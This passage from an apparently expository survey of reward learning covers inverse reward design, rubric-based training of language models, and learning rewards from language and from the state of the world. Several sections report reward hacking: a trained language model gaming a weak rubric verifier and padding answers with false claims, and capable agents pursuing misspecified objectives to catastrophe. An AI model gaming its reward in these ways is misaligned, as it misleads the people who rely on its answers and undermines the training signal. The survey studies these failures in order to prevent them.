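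In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the proxy's weight on lava had no effect in training. A second version modelled reward hacking, in which a system scores well on a measure that no longer matches the goal. The robot had two sensors that gave matching readings for every training cell, but on lava one gave the reading for grass and the other gave the reading for the target. In two harder versions, the robot had no lava feature, only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The designer valued the target at +1, dirt at +0.1 and grass at −0.2. The researchers turned these values into a proxy either by fitting a linear function to 1,000 sample cells or by training a terrain classifier and weighting its output.

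The robot that combined inverse reward design with risk-averse planning entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. It did so even with a linear proxy and no lava feature, because weights that penalised lava explained the training behaviour as well as the proxy did. The classifier version was much harder for every method, because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target before the robot considered the cell's reward.

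The experiments support the mechanism but provide little evidence about real designers, because no person wrote any of the proxies. In the two simpler versions, the researchers picked the proxies at random. The measure was also one-sided, since a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score.

### One proxy for each environment

Designers usually test in several environments, and a change to the reward that fixes the behaviour in one often breaks it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each environment. The robot treats the proxies as independent given the true reward, so it multiplies their probabilities.

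Suppose the owner's true w is 1.5, and a second room has the same direct path but a detour of 8 steps. The robot should go round the rug in the first room and across it in the second. A single proxy that produces this behaviour in both rooms needs a w between 1 and 2. With separate proxies, the owner can set w to 5 for the first room and 0 for the second. Neither value is correct, but when β is large, the behaviour they produce implies that the true w lies between 1 and 2.

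Ratner and colleagues ran two studies in which people used sliders to set reward weights, one with 30 people on a grid-navigation task and one with 60 on a simulated robot arm moving near a person and a vase. Each participant designed both a separate proxy for each environment and a single proxy shared across environments. Across the two studies, separate proxies took 51.4% less time on average, led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and received ease-of-use ratings that were 84.6% higher. Because some of the gain could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work, the researchers also applied the inference to the shared proxy. This reduced the shared proxy's regret in the grid task, but separate proxies still did better in both studies.

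Three follow-up experiments, with 80 people each, showed when the approach helps. It was most useful when each map contained three or four of the five terrain types. With only two types, the shared proxy was easy to write, and with all five, the designer had to get every weight right each time. The approach clearly saved time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. People finished sooner on maps where many different weights produced the right path, but those maps gave less information about the weights, and the resulting reward functions had higher regret elsewhere.

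In all these studies, the researchers showed participants the path they should produce. A real designer also has to decide what good behaviour looks like, and may notice only afterwards that they chose badly.

### Asking the designer to choose

From a finished proxy, the robot can infer which behaviour is best in training but not how the other behaviours compare. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) illustrates the problem with a flight-booking agent. Its designer, Alice, would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. In training, she adjusts the reward until the agent picks a $7 nonstop daytime flight. She gets this result without penalising overnight flights, so the agent later buys one because it is cheap.

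Their remedy is to ask Alice to choose from a small set of proxies, including some that give poor results. For example, the agent can offer two proxies that both ignore layovers, one leading to a $6 overnight flight and the other to an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but choosing the $8 one reveals that she dislikes flying overnight. The agent selects each question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty about the true reward.

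In the rug room, if w = 3, a designer who can write any proxy will write one that produces the detour. In the limit of large β, this choice implies only that w ≥ 1. Suppose instead that the designer has to choose between a proxy that ignores the rug and one that makes the goal worthless, so that the robot stands still. If they choose the second, they prefer a reward of 0 to a reward of 4 − 2w, which implies w ≥ 2. With β = 1, this choice raises the probability of w = 3 to 0.980, compared with 0.892 when they can write any proxy and write w = 3.

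Mindermann and colleagues tested the method with simulated designers in a flight-booking task and a grid world. Even randomly chosen small questions led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers, and well-chosen questions did better still. The agent could also ask the designer to set the weight of a single feature with the others held fixed. Such questions about linear proxies were enough to learn a true reward that depended on interactions between features. But the simulated designers answered using the formula the agent assumed, with the same β, and people may find it hard to compare two proxies that both lead to bad results. Also, no question about proxies can reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from training.

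### Correcting the proxy's mistakes

Corrections can supply evidence that a proxy lacks. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combined corrections with a proxy reward without inferring a true reward function. Their agent learns a value for each action in each state, an estimate of the total proxy reward that will follow. Occasionally, it shows a person a short stretch of its behaviour, and the person can pick a moment and name a better action.

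Each round of training then has two phases. In the first, the agent adjusts its action values until the corrected actions usually score highest, using a loss that falls to zero only when the person's action outscores every alternative by a set margin. In the second, it trains on the proxy reward while keeping that margin for the corrected actions. It also uses an earlier copy of itself to label uncorrected states, which stabilizes training and reduces the number of corrections it needs.

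The main experiments used simulated labellers, which corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps. The table shows scores for four Atari games with the larger of two correction budgets. The "corrections only" column gives the better score from two methods.

| Game | Simulated labeller | Proxy only | Corrections only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 66.1 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 61.5 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |
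| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |

These results are weaker evidence about wrong proxies than they appear. The proxy recorded only the direction of each change in the game's score, and the labeller was an agent trained on that same proxy. The corrections may therefore have helped the agent pursue the proxy faster without changing what it pursued.

The highway-driving experiments are a better test, because the labeller's reward differed from the four proxies, one of which penalised only crashes. With 1,500 corrections, the combined method quickly matched the labeller's driving whichever proxy it used, while training on the proxy alone was unstable and often ended in poor driving. The method also performed well when fewer than a quarter of the corrections were random.

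A small study with human labellers used fewer than 500 corrections per task. In the highway task, the car crashed in 22% of runs, compared with 41% for a car that only imitated the corrections. In Seaquest, where the proxy doesn't properly reward rescuing divers, the agent rescued 3.2 on average, compared with 1.9 for the simulated labeller. The Seaquest result is the clearest sign that corrections can add something the proxy left out. However, the agent stores this information as a preference for certain actions in certain states, so there is no weight on divers that a designer could inspect or transfer to another game.

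### What the robot has to know in advance

Inverse reward design can recover the true reward only if something close to it is among the reward functions the robot considers. The rug room meets this condition because the robot already has rug cells as a feature and 3 as a possible weight. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue. A linear function of these three numbers is unlikely to express what the designer wants, and the method would fail however well the designer chose the proxy.

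The size of this problem depends on what is wrong with the proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites a 2022 classification that separates proxies with the wrong weights from those that measure the wrong thing (errors of ontology) and those that measure the right thing in too few places (errors of scope). Inverse reward design is best suited to wrong weights. It can handle an error of ontology only if the right measurement is already a feature.

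The model of the designer also makes the simplifying assumption that errors are independent, but a designer who habitually forgets about furniture will make the same mistake in every room. With Ratner and colleagues' method, the robot would count five proxies that share this mistake as five separate pieces of evidence.

Risk aversion causes a different problem, because anything absent from training could be good as well as bad. Suppose the two unfamiliar cells on the direct path are equally likely to be a charging strip worth 3 each or a rough surface that costs 2 each. The direct path is worth either 10 or 0, with an average of 5, and the detour is worth 2. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour and gives up 3 on average. It would be just as cautious about a new colour of paint if that colour had its own feature. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot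 would avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expect that the key to using its uncertainty well will be asking the designer follow-up questions.

### Very capable agents and fixed objectives

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to pursue it safely. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

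They compare this agent with two others. One follows a policy chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the true reward, like a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which would fall over and lie there harmlessly. The other is highly capable but pursues an arbitrary reward function, and might rearrange the world in pursuit of it. Performance counts as catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between the two. Their main theorem says that avoiding catastrophe requires

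I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · D(V† ‖ q)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the proxy r̂ carries about the true reward r*. On the right side, q is the average true reward from pursuing an arbitrary objective, plus half a standard deviation. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two coin flips with probabilities V† and q, and it grows as q approaches zero. p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. p matters because a good outcome may turn out to be unreachable, and the designer then needs to have specified another. A list of about 1/p alternatives is enough.

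The bound depends heavily on these numbers. If V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p is one in a million, D is 2.33 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits. A comparison between two options gives at most one bit, so this would take over two million comparisons, which is a lot but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues expect realistic cases to require far more information. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

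The theorem also assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The researchers relax this by grouping outcomes that share the same value, but the groups are still independent of each other. Human preferences are probably more regular, since someone who minds scuffs on a rug is likely to mind scuffs on a sofa. The theorem doesn't show how far a learner can exploit such regularities, which largely determines whether real agents face an impossible burden.

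The theorem can still apply to inverse reward design, even though the method accounts for uncertainty about the reward. The average of many possible reward functions is itself a fixed reward function, and a robot might infer that average once and then maximise it. Marklund and colleagues identify two possible ways to avoid catastrophe. One is to limit the agent's capability. They prove that, under a mild condition, even a proxy with very little information can improve on the uninformed policy if the agent optimises it gently enough. The other is to keep updating the objective through feedback, questions and observation while the agent acts, but they have not yet shown when this would be enough.

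### Rubrics for language models

Many proxies now used to train language models are rubrics. A rubric lists criteria, such as naming a drug's main side effects, for a good answer to a particular question and gives each one a weight. Another model, called the verifier, marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A rubric is therefore a linear reward function whose features are the verifier's marks.

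In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. A verifier model marked which rubric criteria each answer met, and three stronger models checked those marks as judges. With OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as verifier, the reward kept rising while the judges' scores levelled off. Among criteria that the verifier had newly marked as met, the share that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. A typical error was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. With a stronger verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

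A better verifier did not fix the flaws in the rubric. On medical questions, judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they did not. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to criteria that reward an answer for including something, and only 8.6% to criteria about errors or unwanted content. The researchers suggest that this imbalance led the model to write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. They have not tested this by changing the rubrics, and all their judges were language models.

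The missing penalties resemble the missing rug. Someone who writes a rubric with ordinary answers in mind may have no reason to penalise padding, because those answers contain little of it. The rubric would then be weak evidence of the value of the long, crowded answers that training produces. A system using inverse reward design would treat high scores for such answers as possibly unreliable.

Current training methods mostly treat the rubric as the target. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) give a Bayesian description of rubrics, in which general principles are a prior over possible criteria and the rubric for a given question is a draw from the updated distribution. But they find that most systems produce one rubric without any measure of uncertainty, and interpret reward hacking as overfitting to that single estimate. Training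 on several plausible versions of a rubric might help, though they present this as an untested idea. Some systems revise their rubrics as the model changes, but they don't thereby track what the criteria leave uncertain. Automated reward design also aims for a single reward function. *RDA* (2026), for instance, defines the task as finding the reward function whose trained policy best fits an instruction.

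*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) keeps a rubric's criteria fixed but infers their weights from the user's prompt, because equal weights allow several minor style criteria to outweigh a factual error. In *From Relevance to Utility* (2026), however, which compared a model's judgements of search results with human verdicts on 2,000 pairs, weights mattered much less than missing criteria. A full rubric raised agreement from 68.7% to 79.3%. Making all the weights equal lowered agreement by only 0.3 percentage points, while removing the negative criteria lowered it by 6.5.

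Outside rubrics, several recent methods treat a proxy as useful but possibly wrong. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) has people compare the behaviour produced by a hand-written proxy with a reference policy's behaviour, then changes the proxy only where it gave too much reward. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) aims to learn less from rewards that are likely to be wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* most resembles the risk-averse robot in Lavaland, because it trains a policy against a whole set of plausible reward functions. It builds this set from functions that correlate well enough with the true reward, whereas inverse reward design uses the behaviour that the proxy produces in training. The designer therefore has to judge the strength of that correlation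 without being able to observe the true reward.

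## Instructions and descriptions in natural language

A designer who writes a proxy reward has to assign a numerical weight to every feature, but most people would rather say "avoid the rug". To learn a reward function from a sentence, a robot first has to work out which trajectories fit the words (language grounding). It then has to infer why the person chose those words over others (pragmatic inference).

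### From words to a reward

Jeon and colleagues score an instruction by the average reward of the trajectories that fit it. Suppose β = 1 and the owner of the rug can say one of three things.

| Utterance | Trajectories that fit | Average reward if w = 0 | Average reward if w = 3 | Probability of w = 3 after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go to the goal" | Direct path, detour | 3 | 0 | 0.201 |
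| "Avoid the rug" | Detour, standing still | 1 | 1 | 0.835 |
| "Stay put" | Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0.835 |

A robot that reads instructions literally uses only the second column and treats all fitting trajectories as equally good, so when it hears "avoid the rug" it may stand still. A robot that reads them pragmatically also infers the reward. "Avoid the rug" is worth 1 to either owner, so all the evidence comes from what the owner didn't say. An owner with w = 0 would say "go to the goal" 84% of the time, and an owner with w = 3 only 21% of the time. Hearing "avoid the rug" instead therefore raises the probability of w = 3 to 0.835, and a robot that plans with the inferred reward takes the detour.

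Pragmatic inference matters more when the robot doesn't know whether the goal is worth reaching. Jeon and colleagues' example is "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves obeys this instruction, but someone who wanted it to do nothing would have said so. In the rug room, suppose the goal is equally likely to be worth 8 or 3. Before the owner speaks, the detour is worth −0.5 on average, so the robot stands still. Hearing "avoid the rug" raises the probability that the goal is worth 8 from 0.5 to 0.666 and the average value of the detour to 0.33, so the robot sets off. Hearing "stay put" instead would have lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.141.

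These numbers depend on which sentences the robot thinks the owner considered. If the owner could also have said "go round the rug to the goal", hearing "avoid the rug" raises the probability of w = 3 only to 0.720. Nobody can list every sentence a person might have said. The inference from "go to the goal" is especially risky, because the owner may have forgotten the rug or thought it too obvious to mention.

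### Learning what commands refer to

Early research concentrated on grounding. In *From Language to Goals*, Fu, Korattikara and colleagues (2019) argued that a command should determine the reward and leave the robot to work out the route. "Go to the fruit bowl" requires a different route in every house, but a reward function that recognises fruit bowls works in all of them. They trained a neural network to take a command and a view of the surroundings and output a reward, using inverse reinforcement learning on ten demonstrations per task. The data covered 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts, with commands of the form "go to X" or "move X to Y". The table shows how often each method succeeded.

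| Method | New tasks in familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the best actions | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Learned reward | 51.9% | 36.4% |
| Network trained on the true reward | 74.1% | 65.7% |

The learned reward transferred much better than imitation, but these figures assume a planner that knows the whole house. When an ordinary learning algorithm had to explore instead, success in new houses fell to 8.0%. Fu and colleagues suggest that small errors in the learned reward drew the robot elsewhere before it found the large reward at the goal. The network also often rewarded the robot for carrying an object to the right place without putting it down. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals* (Zhou and Small, 2020) later improved generalisation by relabelling trajectories with other goals during training.

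### Feedback in people's own words

Commands from a fixed grammar are a small part of what people say to a learner. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) paired 208 online workers as teachers and learners for a game in which the learner had eight seconds per level to collect coloured shapes worth between −10 and 10 points. Only the teacher could see the values, and after each level the teacher could write anything to the learner in a chat. Over ten levels, 63% of the episodes contained evaluations such as "good job", 34% contained descriptions such as "yellow is bad", and 6% contained statements about what the learner should have done. Teachers started with descriptions and moved to evaluations as the learners improved.

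The researchers built a learner that reduces each message to a sentiment score ζ and a list f of the features it refers to. It then assumes

ζ ~ Normal(f · w, σ²)

so that the weights w of the reward function explain the sentiment, with some noise of variance σ². For an evaluation, f counts the features of what the learner just did. For a remark about what it should have done, f counts the features of that alternative, and for a description, f marks the features that the teacher named.

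If the owner in the rug room says "good job" after the detour, the praise doesn't change the weight on the rug, because f contains the goal and six steps but no rug cells. "I don't like seeing you on the rug" changes only that weight. Unlike the Boltzmann model, the sentiment model doesn't compare the detour with the paths the owner rejected.

A pragmatic version added two rules of thumb. If a message named a feature without any sentiment, as in "pink circles", it treated the message as approval. It also lowered the weight of every feature the teacher didn't mention. The researchers then paired 148 new teachers with the artificial learners.

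| Learner | Average share of the highest possible score |
|---|---|
| Literal | 34.7% |
| Neural network trained on the earlier games | 35.0% |
| Pragmatic | 42.8% |
| Human | 44.3% |

The pragmatic learner came close to human performance, even though human learners could also see their scores and so had extra information about the reward. However, the game suited the second rule because only colour and shape determined the reward, and teachers could name the important combinations in a few words. In a house, an owner who says "thanks for bringing the eggs" does not imply that the rug is unimportant.

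### When a description generalises further

In *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), the researchers asked when a helpful speaker should tell a listener what to do and when they should explain what matters. An instruction names an action, while a description gives the value of a feature. In their task, a guide advises a tourist who is picking mushrooms. The tourist picks one mushroom from a patch that the guide can see, then continues alone to patches that the guide can't see. The total number of patches is the horizon, H, and the value of an utterance is

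U = (1/H) · U_present + (1 − 1/H) · U_future

U_present is the tourist's expected reward in the visible patch after hearing the utterance, and U_future is the expected reward averaged over all possible patches. As H grows, the speaker should care more about unseen patches.

There are nine kinds of mushroom, and a tourist picks one mushroom from each patch of three. Green adds 2 to a mushroom's value and blue subtracts 2, spots add 1 and stripes subtract 1, and red and solid add nothing. Suppose the visible patch contains three red mushrooms, one spotted, one solid and one striped. The instruction "take the spotted red one" earns 1 there, but only a third of all patches contain that mushroom. Across all patches, a tourist who takes it when possible and otherwise picks at random averages 0.25. The description "green is worth +2" doesn't help in the visible patch, where a random pick averages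 0. But 76% of all patches contain a green mushroom, and a tourist who knows only this description averages about 1.28 across all patches. If the tourist visits only the visible patch, the instruction earns 1 and the description earns 0. If the tourist also visits one other patch, the averages per patch are almost equal, at 0.63 for the instruction and 0.64 for the description. Over four patches, the instruction averages 0.44 and the description 0.96.

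The rug room shows the same difference. Even if a robot reads "take the detour" pragmatically, the instruction implies only w ≥ 1 in the limit of large β. In another room, where the rug covers one cell of the direct path, the detour is best only if w ≥ 2, so the robot can't tell which way to go. The description "Each rug cell costs 3" tells it that w = 3, so it can work out that the detour is best in both rooms.

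The researchers recruited 119 people to act as guides and kept the 99 who passed the comprehension and attention checks. Each guide advised 28 tourists by choosing an instruction or a description from menus, which produced 2,772 utterances. The guides preferred instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit and descriptions when there were two or four, as the theory predicts. The researchers then tested how much each type of listener could learn from these utterances. The pragmatic listeners inferred which reward function would have made the guide's choice a good one, given a horizon (the number of patches to visit). Regret here is the reward a listener lost over 25 picks while it continued to learn from experience.

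| Listener | Average reward in a new patch | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows H | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers H | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A listener that always knew the best mushroom would average 1.75, and the best listener scored a little over half of that after a single utterance. The listener that inferred the horizon could use the form of the advice as a clue, since an instruction suggests that the guide was thinking about one patch and a description suggests that they were thinking further ahead. This protects it from assuming too long a horizon. *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), from the same research group, found in simulations that a listener that made this mistake overgeneralised and did worse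 than a literal one.

Pragmatic inference added 0.42 to the average reward in a new patch when guides gave instructions, but reduced it by 0.07 when they gave descriptions. In the model, guides exaggerate when that would lead to better choices, for example by saying that spots are worth +2, but people nearly always gave the true value. In the earlier chat game, the pragmatic rules helped most with descriptions, probably because chat messages such as "pink circles" left out the value, which the menus required guides to state. How much a listener should read into a description therefore depends on how complete it is.

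Outside an experiment, a single sentence often both gives an instruction and describes what the speaker wants. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studied a flight-booking game in which one player had hidden preferences and told another which of three flights to book. If a player asks for "the JetBlue flight", that flight may also be expensive, but the wording suggests that the player cares about the airline. Lin and colleagues modelled each utterance as a mixture of pointing to the best flight and describing the speaker's preferences. Using 2,568 utterances, they trained models to predict the best flight in new sets of three, where random guessing would be right a third of the time.

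A model that used only the flight the speaker pointed to was right 52.8% of the time. A model that used only the words, as a description, was right 57.8% of the time, and the combined model 59.1%. The words were most useful early on, because people mention what they care about most. But people tend to repeat themselves, while each new flight they choose provides some evidence about every feature. The test used the 91 highest-scoring games, so these speakers communicated better than most.

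### Grounding with language models

In all these studies, researchers had to supply the grounding or train it for a particular task. A large language model already relates "rug" to carpets, dirt and shoes, so it can now do much of the grounding. For example, it can turn a description into reward code. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) calls this ability unsurprising, since the internet contains reward code for simulated robots, but points out that the program needs a symbolic description of the environment. The program can't penalise rug cells, for instance, if no variable records them.

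*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) found that the reward code models wrote often contained syntax errors or referred to variables that didn't exist, so its method generates several candidates and discards invalid ones. The method also separates preferences about how to carry out a step, such as avoiding a stool while carrying an egg, from preferences about which step comes next. Code that runs can still fail to capture the full instruction. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier systems often trained robots that reached the goal but ignored how the instruction told them to do it. Its system has a vision-language model watch the resulting behaviour, summarise what went wrong and revise the code. On 16 simulated manipulation tasks, this system followed the instructions much more closely than the other methods,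 with similar success rates.

*Masked IRL* (2025) instead uses the language model to clarify an ambiguous instruction and mark which parts of the state matter, and learns the reward itself from demonstrations. In the rug room, the robot would learn from the instruction to ignore the colour of the walls, and from the owner's path how far to go to avoid the rug. With ambiguous instructions, this method did significantly better than Fu and colleagues' approach of feeding the words into the reward network. On preferences it hadn't seen in training, it did best when it both clarified the instruction and masked irrelevant features.

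Unlike pushes or comparisons, language can also add a feature that the designer left out. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (October 2026) describes FLEX, a system that edits a robot's features in response to spoken or written corrections. In a study with real users and a simulated robot arm, FLEX learned the intended reward by the end of a series of corrections and kept performing well, while the other methods got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features. The researchers chose the reward and showed participants the ideal trajectory, so the study did not test whether people can work out what to ask for.

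People can also say how a trajectory should change. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (Yang, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a person watches one robot trajectory and says something like "move farther from the stove". The system represents trajectories and sentences as vectors in the same space, so adding the sentence's vector to the trajectory's gives a vector that represents a hypothetical improved trajectory. The system then trains a reward function to score the improved trajectory above the original. It also trains the function to score that trajectory above those that other sentences would have produced, because the person could have mentioned speed or height but chose the stove. The same inference applies to the owner's choice of "avoid the rug" in the rug room.

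In their user study, participants gave this method subjective scores 23.9% higher than learning from comparisons, and it was 11.3% more time-efficient. *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, an overview by Bıyık, one of the researchers, describes the saving from this kind of feedback as almost a factor of two, so the size of the saving probably depends on how it is measured. The overview also describes ReWiND, a reward model that predicts how much of an instruction a robot in a video has completed. ReWiND learns from a few demonstrations. It also learns from videos paired with the wrong instruction, which count as no progress, and from videos played partly backwards to imitate failure.

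### Written critiques

For chatbots, the closest equivalent of "move farther from the stove" is a written critique of an answer. Unlike a rubric, a critique is written after seeing the answer, so it can address unexpected faults. *Bridging the Gap* (Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues) describes an early method in which people criticised a model's summaries, the model wrote several revisions, and the researchers trained it on the revision that best matched the critique. This method turns the critique into a demonstration without learning a reward function. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) also avoids a reward function, arguing that a single number captures far less than a critique does.

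In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead use critiques to train the reward model, which writes a critique of two answers and then picks the better one. Standard training rewards the model only for picking the right answer, which it can do half the time by guessing. They found that 20–30% of correct picks, even by leading models, came with a flawed critique. In one example, the model praised the upbeat tone of a message to a friend who had lost his job, while the human critic thought it dismissed the friend's feelings.

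Their method gives a reward of 0 for a wrong pick, 1 for a right pick, and up to 2 for a right pick whose critique also matches the main points of a human critique. This improved both the critiques and the picks. Because human critiques are expensive, they trained another model to predict the reward for examples without one. This worked about as well as having human critiques for all the data. But a critique can differ from one person's and still be sound, so the 20–30% figure may include some legitimate disagreement.

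People can also give reasons for ordinary comparisons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) criticises earlier robot research for treating language as just another input and ignoring the rationale it contains. If someone says they prefer a path because it avoids the rug, the robot has less reason to attribute the preference to another feature the path happens to have.

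### The language model as an unverified reward model

A serious objection to all these methods is that a language model's interpretation of an instruction is itself an unchecked reward model. *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists brittle grounding and hidden biases among the unsolved problems with language-derived rewards. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that training can reinforce the biases of a model that writes critiques or judges answers.

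Such an error can be hard to notice. Suppose a language model wrongly classifies the detour as too close to the rug, so that only standing still counts as avoiding it. If the goal is again equally likely to be worth 8 or 3, hearing "avoid the rug" now lowers the probability that it is worth 8 to 0.281, whereas the correct grounding raised it to 0.666. The robot seems obedient because standing still does avoid the rug, but it has learned something false about the goal that will affect what it does in other rooms.

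Language models can also be too confident about what a speaker means. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026) tested models on building instructions that left out details. When the speaker meant what the context suggested, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini chose the expected reading in 98%, 92.4% and 88.8% of cases. With a more literal speaker, for whom that reading was often wrong, the models mostly kept using it. Even when feedback suggested it was probably a mistake, GPT chose it in 79% of cases, Claude in 92.4% and Gemini in 70%. Language models may need an explicit way to revise their view of the speaker, as the listener that inferred the guide's horizon had.

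Automatic checks address part of the problem. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that feedback turned into reward code must compile, run and accurately reflect the original intent. A computer can test the first two requirements, but the third depends on what the person meant. Lee and colleagues' system tests it by having a model watch the robot, which can expose a reward that produces the wrong behaviour. But if this model misunderstands "avoid" in the same way as the model that wrote the reward, it will approve a robot that stands still.

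A stronger reply is to keep some human evidence that doesn't depend on the model's interpretation. Wang and colleagues compared ways of deciding whether a critique was sound, using 49 examples that they had labelled. GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when it judged the critiques directly, and 86% of the time when it only had to compare their main points with those of a human critique. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that a model can be much better at checking a critique against a person's than at judging it without one.

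Robots can learn from physical corrections as well as language. *QuickLAP* (2025) combines pushes with speech, and it learned rewards better than a method that used pushes alone. Its user study also showed why neither source is enough by itself. Participants said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't correspond to any of the robot's features, and one told the robot to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly pushing it closer. Participants did not find the combined system significantly easier to use or more predictable.

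The robot can also reveal how it interprets an instruction. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about and then asks for demonstrations. The researchers compared this with asking without explanation and with showing the robot's current behaviour first. In the rug room, the owner could not tell from watching the robot stand still whether it had misinterpreted "avoid" or placed no value on the goal. If the robot said it was unsure how close to the rug it could go, the owner could demonstrate the detour.

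## The state of the world before the robot acts

A robot new to a house has received no pushes, stop signals or instructions, but it can look around. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of an elaborate house of cards. Most people who came across it would avoid knocking it down, even if they had never seen one before, because somebody must have cared about it to put so much effort into building it.

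Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this idea into a reward learning method. People have been acting on their preferences in the house, so its current state reflects those preferences. This evidence is most useful for preferences that people forget to state because the world already satisfies them. An owner who sends the robot to the door may not think to mention the intact vase on the way.

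### Adding up the possible pasts

The robot sees the current state, s₀, but none of the actions that led to it. Shah and colleagues therefore add up the probabilities of all the pasts that could have ended there:

p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T) · Π π(a_t | s_t, θ) · P(s_t+1 | s_t, a_t)

The sum covers every trajectory of T steps that ends in s₀, and the product covers the steps of each trajectory. p(s₋T) is the probability of the state T steps ago. The dynamics P give the probability of each next state given the current state and action. π is the policy of the person, whom the paper calls Alice, under the reward weights θ. At each step, she chooses an action Boltzmann-rationally, based on her expected future reward.

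Suppose that the owner of the rug crossed the room three times before the robot arrived, taking either the direct path or the detour each time, and that walking on the rug always leaves a mark. Only one of the eight possible pasts, three detours in a row, would leave the rug clean. With β = 1, the probability of that past is 0.982³ = 0.947 if w = 3 and 0.119³ = 0.0017 if w = 0. Seeing a clean rug therefore raises the probability of w = 3 from 0.5 to 0.998.

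This figure assumes that the three trips took place. If the house had been empty, the rug would be clean whatever the owner thought of it, so the probability should stay at 0.5. If the robot allows a one-in-ten chance that the house was empty, the clean rug raises the probability only to 0.904. With that allowance, the probability stays below 0.91 however many trips the robot assumes were made if the house was occupied.

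Jeon and colleagues fit this evidence into their scheme by treating the state as the chosen option and valuing it by the average reward of the pasts that lead to it. This gives 0.970 instead of 0.998 in the rug room. The average gives equal weight to all seven pasts that leave a mark, although an owner who didn't mind the rug would most likely have crossed it every time.

People may reason in a similar way. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger propose that observers work out what an unseen person was thinking by reconstructing the behaviour that left the physical evidence.

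### How the algorithm finds the weights

Shah and colleagues call their algorithm Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP). It starts with a guess at θ and repeatedly adjusts it to make the observed state more likely. If actions have predictable results, the direction of each adjustment is

∇ ln p(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(τ | s₀, θ) · (Φ(τ) − F(s₋T))

Here τ is a possible past, and P(τ | s₀, θ) is its probability given the observed state and the current guess θ. Φ(τ) is the feature count of that past, and F(s₋T) is the count the robot would expect from the same starting state if θ were correct. The adjustment therefore raises the weights of features that were more common in the likely pasts than expected under θ. When actions have uncertain results, another term keeps the algorithm from treating a chance outcome as something Alice intended.

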